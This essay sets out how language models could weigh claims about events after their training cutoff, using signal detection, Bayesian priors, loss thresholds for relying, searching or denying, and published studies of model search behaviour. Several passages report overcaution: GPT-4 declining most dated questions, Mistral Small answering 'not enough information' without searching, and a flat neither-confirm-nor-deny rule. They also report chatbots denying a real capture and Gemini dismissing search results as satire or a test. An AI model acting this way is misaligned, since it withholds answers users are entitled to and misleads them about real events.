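False claims are essential to this experiment because a model could accept more true claims of one kind merely by accepting more claims of that kind. Three hypothetical models show the difference. Each accepts 84 per cent of true scheduled claims and 50 per cent of true rare ones:

| Model | False scheduled claims accepted | False rare claims accepted | d′, scheduled | d′, rare |
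|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 16% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 16% | 16% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 50% | 2% | 1 | 2 |

The measure d′, pronounced "d-prime", comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. If a model accepts true and false claims equally often, d′ is 0.

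Model A distinguishes true from false claims equally well for scheduled and unanticipated changes, but it is more likely to accept claims about scheduled ones. Model B is better at judging claims about scheduled changes, and Model C is better at judging claims about rare ones. A test with only true claims would give all three models the same scores.

The *misinformation playbook* study had language models rate how believable true and false claims about recent events were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Flash initially gave true claims an average of 5.26 and false ones 4.38. After it received a description of common persuasion tactics, its average for true claims fell to 4.82, while its average for false ones stayed the same. With an added reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false, the averages were 5.40 for true claims and 3.44 for false ones.

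The study's 40 true claims include some about scheduled events, such as the opening of the Paris Olympics, and some about shocks, such as the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. The researchers analyzed the two kinds together but published the ratings, so others could compare the two. The claims cover only eight events, so that comparison would be a pilot at best.

### How much doubt is right?

Rare changes have lower priors, so some extra doubt about them is justified. A difference in belief shows an error only if its size doesn't match what the priors justify. To calculate the right probability for each claim, researchers need a prior from past records and a source with a known likelihood ratio. They could tell the model how often the source reports such events when they happen and when they don't.

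Suppose the likelihood ratio is 20 for every report, and a hypothetical model starts with the correct priors:

| Claim | Prior | Calculated probability after the report | Model's probability | Likelihood ratio implied by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named candidate won | 50% | 95% | 90% | 9 |
| The club dismissed its coach | 23% | 86% | 73% | 9 |
| A foreign force captured the president | 0.02% | 0.4% | 30% | About 2,100 |

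The model greatly overestimates the probability of the capture and slightly underestimates the probabilities of the other two claims, even though it gives the capture a much lower probability than the election result. The last column is the model's odds after the report divided by its odds before. Asking for the probability both before and after the report shows whether a wrong answer comes from a poor prior or a poor judgement of the report.

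With enough claims, the researchers could fit one equation to all the answers:

log(odds after) = a + b × log(prior odds) + c × log(likelihood ratio) + d × S

S is 1 for scheduled changes and 0 for others. A model that followed Bayes' rule exactly would have a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 0. If b is near 0, the model ignores base rates. If a is positive, it accepts reports too readily in general. If d is positive, it favours scheduled changes by more than their higher prior justifies. Estimating d would distinguish a model that uses the calendar to estimate probabilities from one that favours elections over invasions because they are more familiar.

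The share of claims that a model accepts is not comparable with these calculated probabilities. If 100 reports each have a 95 per cent chance of being true, a model that has to answer yes or no should normally accept all 100, not 95. The share of true claims is also artificial. Half the reports of captures in the test would be true, whereas the calculated probability in the example is 0.4 per cent. A model that gave each report a probability of 0.4 per cent would look badly calibrated unless the researchers weighted true and false reports by their real-world frequencies.

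Rare events would be the hardest to collect. The experiment would need about 300 claims in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 80 and 70 per cent. Phukan and colleagues found 2,078 deaths in five months, but finding 300 events that each had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in a given year would mean following about 300,000 people, companies and institutions for a year. Rewording the same few shocks would produce more prompts but not more independent events.

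## What should a model do with the difference?

A model's response to a claim should depend on how likely the claim is to be true, how much harm each kind of error would do, and whether the model can check it. A 95 per cent chance that a named candidate won an election is good enough for answering a quiz question, but perhaps not for drafting an ambassador's letter of congratulation.

### The threshold for relying on a claim

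Relying on a claim means answering as if it were true, for example by addressing a letter to the health minister whom the user named. Call the probability of the claim after the report p, the loss from accepting a falsehood L_a and the loss from rejecting a truth L_r. If the model relies on the claim, it makes an error with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_a. If it doesn't, the expected loss is p × L_r. Relying on the claim is better when

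(1 − p) × L_a < p × L_r

Adding p × L_a to both sides and dividing by L_a + L_r gives the threshold:

p > L_a / (L_a + L_r)

If accepting a falsehood and rejecting a truth are equally bad, the threshold for accepting a claim is a 50 per cent probability that it is true. The threshold rises to 90 per cent if accepting a falsehood is nine times as bad as rejecting a truth, and falls to 10 per cent if rejecting a truth is nine times as bad as accepting a falsehood.

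Whether an event was scheduled affects p, the probability that a claim about it is true, but not the threshold p has to meet. If a reported election result and a reported invasion are equally probable and have the same consequences, a model should treat them the same way. Setting a higher threshold for unanticipated events would count their rarity twice, because p already reflects it.

### When to search

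Searching has a cost, c, in time and money. If a search always settled the question, the expected loss from searching would be c whatever the probability. Searching is then the best option when c is smaller than both of the other expected losses, which means that p lies in the range

c / L_r < p < 1 − c / L_a

If a search settles the question with probability s and otherwise reveals nothing, it is worth running when c is less than s times the smaller of the two losses.

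The table applies this to an election result and the capture of a president. As in the earlier examples, a report with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability of the election result from 50 to 95 per cent and that of the capture from 0.02 to 0.4 per cent. The losses are invented, and the example assumes that a search adds a loss of 0.1 and always succeeds.

| Request | p | L_a | L_r | Threshold | Loss if relying | Loss if not relying | Best option |
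|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz question about the election | 95% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.95 | Rely on it |
| Official letter to the winner | 95% | 100 | 20 | 83% | 5 | 19 | Search |
| Quiz question about the capture | 0.4% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.004 | Leave it out |
| Advice to a traveller in the capital | 0.4% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 4 | Search |

For the quiz, searching is worthwhile only if a claim's probability is between 10 and 90 per cent, so neither the election nor the capture qualifies. The football coach's dismissal does, because the same report raised its probability to 86 per cent. When little is at stake, a model should use searches to check claims that could easily go either way, rather than the least likely ones.

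The traveller's case is different because a needless day indoors does little harm and walking into fighting could be fatal. Searching is worthwhile at any probability from 0.01 to 90 per cent. If the model can't search, it should still advise staying indoors. It can do so without believing the report, which is 99.6 per cent likely to be false. It should give the same advice in the first minutes after an event, when a search might have only a 5 per cent chance of settling the question.

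Declining to rely on a claim is also different from denying it. A denial helps if the claim is a hoax but can do serious harm if it is true. If D is the loss from denying a real event and w is the loss from leaving a hoax uncorrected, denial is better than silence only when

p < w / (w + D)

If a wrong denial is 1,000 times as harmful as an uncorrected hoax, the model should deny an event only when its probability is below about 0.1 per cent, so it shouldn't deny even the capture. If the ratio is 100, the limit is about 1 per cent, and the model could deny the capture. When someone mentions a coup, that is also some evidence that it happened, which is a further reason not to deny it. The model can instead say that it can't confirm the event and that such events are very rare.

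### Neither confirming nor denying

A flat rule avoids these calculations. For example, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in its version of 9 November, tells Claude not to confirm or deny claims about events after May 2026 without a search. If someone asks who holds an office, Claude should give the latest name it knows, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. The April 2026 instructions for Opus 4.7, included in Anthropic's older collection *System Prompts*, already had Claude avoid "agreeing with or denying" such claims.

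These instructions cover only part of Claude's use. According to Anthropic's current *System prompts* index page, the company publishes one version for each current model and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search on, and developers who build on the model directly don't receive these updates.

A model that follows the flat rule never vouches for a hoax or denies a real coup. It also doesn't need accurate probabilities, which helps because many models can state today's date without taking it into account. Under this rule, people gain nothing by inventing news that matches scheduled events.

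The main problem is that the model gives the same reply to a near-certainty and a wild rumour. Suppose a user tells Opus 5 in February 2027 that a new US House of Representatives has taken office. The dates of the November election and the January handover were fixed long before the model's cutoff, so the claim is almost certainly true. Confirming it would also fit another line in the instructions, under which Claude should answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026 would" if talking to someone from today's date. Such a person would confirm that there was a new House and leave open which party controlled it.

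The instruction to give the latest known name for an office-holder has a similar weakness. Once a president's last permitted term has ended, that name is almost certainly wrong. Saying when the term was due to end would be more useful. In the September instructions for Fable 5.1, Anthropic also asks Claude to say it doesn't know a fact or name if it has no real basis for one. A constitutional end date is a real basis for saying that a president has left, though not for naming the successor.

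Users also learn very little from a model that is equally cautious about everything. When Zhang and Choi put their dated questions to GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to answer 86 per cent of them. It declined 95 per cent of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, and 79 per cent of those whose answers hadn't. By these figures, the answer had changed for about 53 per cent of the questions it declined, compared with 49 per cent of the whole set, so users learned almost nothing from a refusal about whether the old answer was still right. GPT-4 is an old model, but any model that treats all events after its cutoff alike would have the same problem.

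### Exceptions written by hand

Anthropic has sometimes added particular events to Claude's instructions, including the result of a scheduled election. The February 2026 instructions for Opus 4.6 included a note that Donald Trump had beaten Kamala Harris in November 2024 and had taken office in January 2025. Both events came before that model's reliable cutoff, which Anthropic gave as the end of May 2025. The note may have been a precaution, since models sometimes name an earlier office-holder even when they have learned the newer one. The April instructions for Opus 4.7, whose cutoff was eight months later, no longer included the note.

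The other event surprised even Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, and forced the company to disable both models abruptly. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. The instructions for Opus 5, whose knowledge ends in May, contained a notice about the suspension by 9 August, when Willison quoted it, and still contained it on 9 November. Anthropic also has Claude search for newer information when it can, since things may have changed after the notice was written.

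A notice like this works for a shock the developer knows many users will ask about, such as one involving its own products. It can't cover the thousands of other shocks users might mention, or help in the minutes before anyone has written it. Expected changes are easier to prepare for. Between 30 October and 9 November, Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in the list of current models it gives Opus 5. For the American midterm elections, it planned a banner to direct people with questions about registration or polling places to a voter-information service.

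### Always searching

A model that searches for every post-cutoff claim doesn't need to estimate the chance of a change first. It can find a coup as readily as an election result, and it doesn't depend on its developer to write a notice. The loss from searching is also small compared with the loss from a serious error. In the table, searching has a loss of 0.1, while the best alternative for the official letter has an expected loss of 5.

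Searching for everything would still waste effort, and it doesn't always improve answers. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same 1,000 prompts from real users, first letting each model decide when to search and then turning search off. The answers were scored for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. The scores below cover only the prompts for which each model chose to search.

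| Model | Prompts searched | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Claude searched most often and was the only model whose accuracy fell, although its answers became more complete. The judge's scores were within one point of human scores only 67 to 77 per cent of the time, so small differences are weak evidence. The prompts also covered all kinds of subjects, and search probably helps more with claims about recent events, which a model can't have learned about in training.

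It is also hard to make a model search every time. Amani and colleagues took published, reverse-engineered copies of the instructions OpenAI gives three of its models, and gave each model the instructions written for the others. o4-mini searched on 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those for GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on at most 169 under any of the instructions. A written rule to search for every post-cutoff claim might therefore work only partly.

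*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested whether models search when they need to, using 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs. GPT-5 mini searched for 92 per cent of the news questions and Grok 4 Fast for 90 per cent, while both searched for only 1 per cent of the questions about widely known facts, so models can search selectively. Mistral Small searched for only 20 per cent of the news questions. For most of the others, it chose the option that there wasn't enough information, even though its search tool could have supplied some. When it searched, it was right 38 times out of 39.

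GPT-5 mini and Grok searched more often when a news question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". GPT-5 mini searched 98 per cent of the time with a cue and 82 per cent without one, and Grok searched 99 per cent of the time with a cue and 77 per cent without one. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers defined the cues after seeing the results and didn't give all the models the same instructions. Their method also counted every reply from Google's Gemini as a search, so it can't show when that model searches.

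Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, made by wording just over 200 questions three ways each. Opus 4.7 searched in response to 92 per cent of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 95 per cent. All three sample questions that Anthropic published contain the year 2026, the kind of cue that made other models search more. The test also measured only whether Claude searched, not whether its answer was correct, and it included no unexpected events for comparison. Someone asking why soldiers are on the streets may not mention a date, so models that respond to such cues could check elections more reliably than coups, though neither test examined this.

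A model still needs a prior after a successful search, because it must judge whether the reports it finds are true, copied from one another or out of date. Zhang and Choi found that replacing a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2021 raised a question-answering system's accuracy on 2021 answers from 17.1 to 19.6 per cent, but lowered its calibration error only from 0.433 to 0.370. Their duration-based correction, which uses expected rates of change, made the system's confidence more realistic than the newer documents did, with an error of 0.235 on the 2018 copy.

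### Searching when a change is likely

A model can also use base rates to decide when to search. Zhang and Choi tested this with a system that first answered from memory and then estimated how long its answer was likely to stay true. If there was at least a 50 per cent chance that the answer had changed by 2021, a second system looked it up in the newer copy of Wikipedia.

| Method | Correct answers | Questions looked up |
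|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 17.4% | 0% |
| Always look up | 19.6% | 100% |
| Look up if a change is likely | 20.5% | 45.7% |

The selective method avoided more than half of the searches and was slightly more accurate than always searching. Searching for the same share of questions at random would have given about 18.4 per cent accuracy. The test had only 322 questions and the lead over always searching was about three of them, so the saving in searches is better established than the gain in accuracy. In a second test, the system chose between answers from the two copies of Wikipedia using confidence adjusted for each copy's age. It scored 19.3 per cent, nearly matching the newer copy alone, while using the newer copy for 45 per cent of questions.

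A model's internal activations might provide another signal. Elbadry and colleagues write that searching when their probe detects an outdated fact gives comparable accuracy at lower cost, but they report no figures for either. They did find that a filter that flagged only the most uncertain answers missed 55 per cent of cases in which a model named a former office-holder as the current one. A model that searched only when unsure would leave most of those errors uncorrected.

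### Do base rates fail when news matters most?

Critics can object that weighting by base rates works for elections, which are easy to look up anyway, but fails for invasions and disasters, when people most need accurate news. The objection is correct for Zhang and Choi's search rule, which triggers a search only after one half-life. That is 2.3 years for the health minister and almost 700 years for removal by a foreign force, at a rate of 0.001 a year. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that a fact that normally changes once a decade may change after one year, and that their system may then remain confident in the old answer.

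Facts can also change faster during a crisis. Piryani and colleagues give the example of the American inflation rate, which may need checking much more often when the economy is unstable. Since models often miss such shifts, a rule based on their estimates of the normal rate of change will be least reliable when events are moving fast.

But that rule ignores both the user's report and the stakes. A search is most valuable when the probability is close to the threshold, because either choice then carries a large risk. If missing a real event would be far worse than heeding a false report, the threshold is very low, and the claims most worth checking are improbable ones. The traveller's question is therefore worth a search even at 0.4 per cent. A low prior is a reason to look for better evidence before relying on the report, but it doesn't justify ignoring the report.

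The objection still has some merit when the stakes are low. Of 1,000 quiz requests about captures like the one in the table, about four would involve a real capture, and a model that didn't search would leave out all four. Searching every time would take 100 units of effort to prevent 4 units of loss. It is reasonable to leave the captures out as long as the model doesn't also tell those four users that nothing happened. The chatbots that denied Maduro's capture made that mistake. Perplexity's reduced effort on the question was also a mistake, because an improbable claim with serious consequences calls for more checking.

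Search results also have to be able to change the model's conclusion. Raising a 0.02 per cent prior to 95 per cent requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 95,000. Real coverage can provide evidence that strong, as the estimate for Zubiaga's death reports showed. But a model that dismisses every page it finds as satire or a test, as Gemini 3 Pro did in its reasoning, will stay near its prior no matter how often it searches.

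### Choosing between the policies

Over the four requests in the table, a model with a search tool has a total expected loss of about 0.25 if it weighs probabilities and stakes, and 0.4 if it always searches. Without search, the total is about 6 if it weighs probabilities and about 24 if it never relies on a post-cutoff claim. A model following this last rule could do better in practice by writing the ambassador's letter to the person the user named and adding that it can't confirm the result. The totals depend entirely on the invented losses, but they show that base rates matter much more when a model can't search.

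Rough probabilities are often good enough. If a model put the capture at 4 per cent instead of 0.4, its best responses to the quiz and the traveller would stay the same. A mistake about the date can do more damage. A model that is almost sure the election hasn't happened yet may give the winner a prior of only 0.5 per cent, as in the earlier example, and the report will raise that only to 9 per cent. That is just below the 10 per cent at which a search becomes worthwhile for the quiz, so the model would leave out a genuine result without checking.

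Until models handle dates more reliably, it is safer for them to search whenever a post-cutoff claim affects the answer, even if the calculation shows that searching isn't quite worthwhile. The model would then use base rates to decide how much evidence to look for, and what to tell the user if search is unavailable or finds nothing. For the new House of Representatives, it could confirm the handover and say that it doesn't know the result. For the captured president, it could say that it has found no confirmation, that such captures are very rare but do happen, and that anyone in the capital should be careful until there is clearer news.
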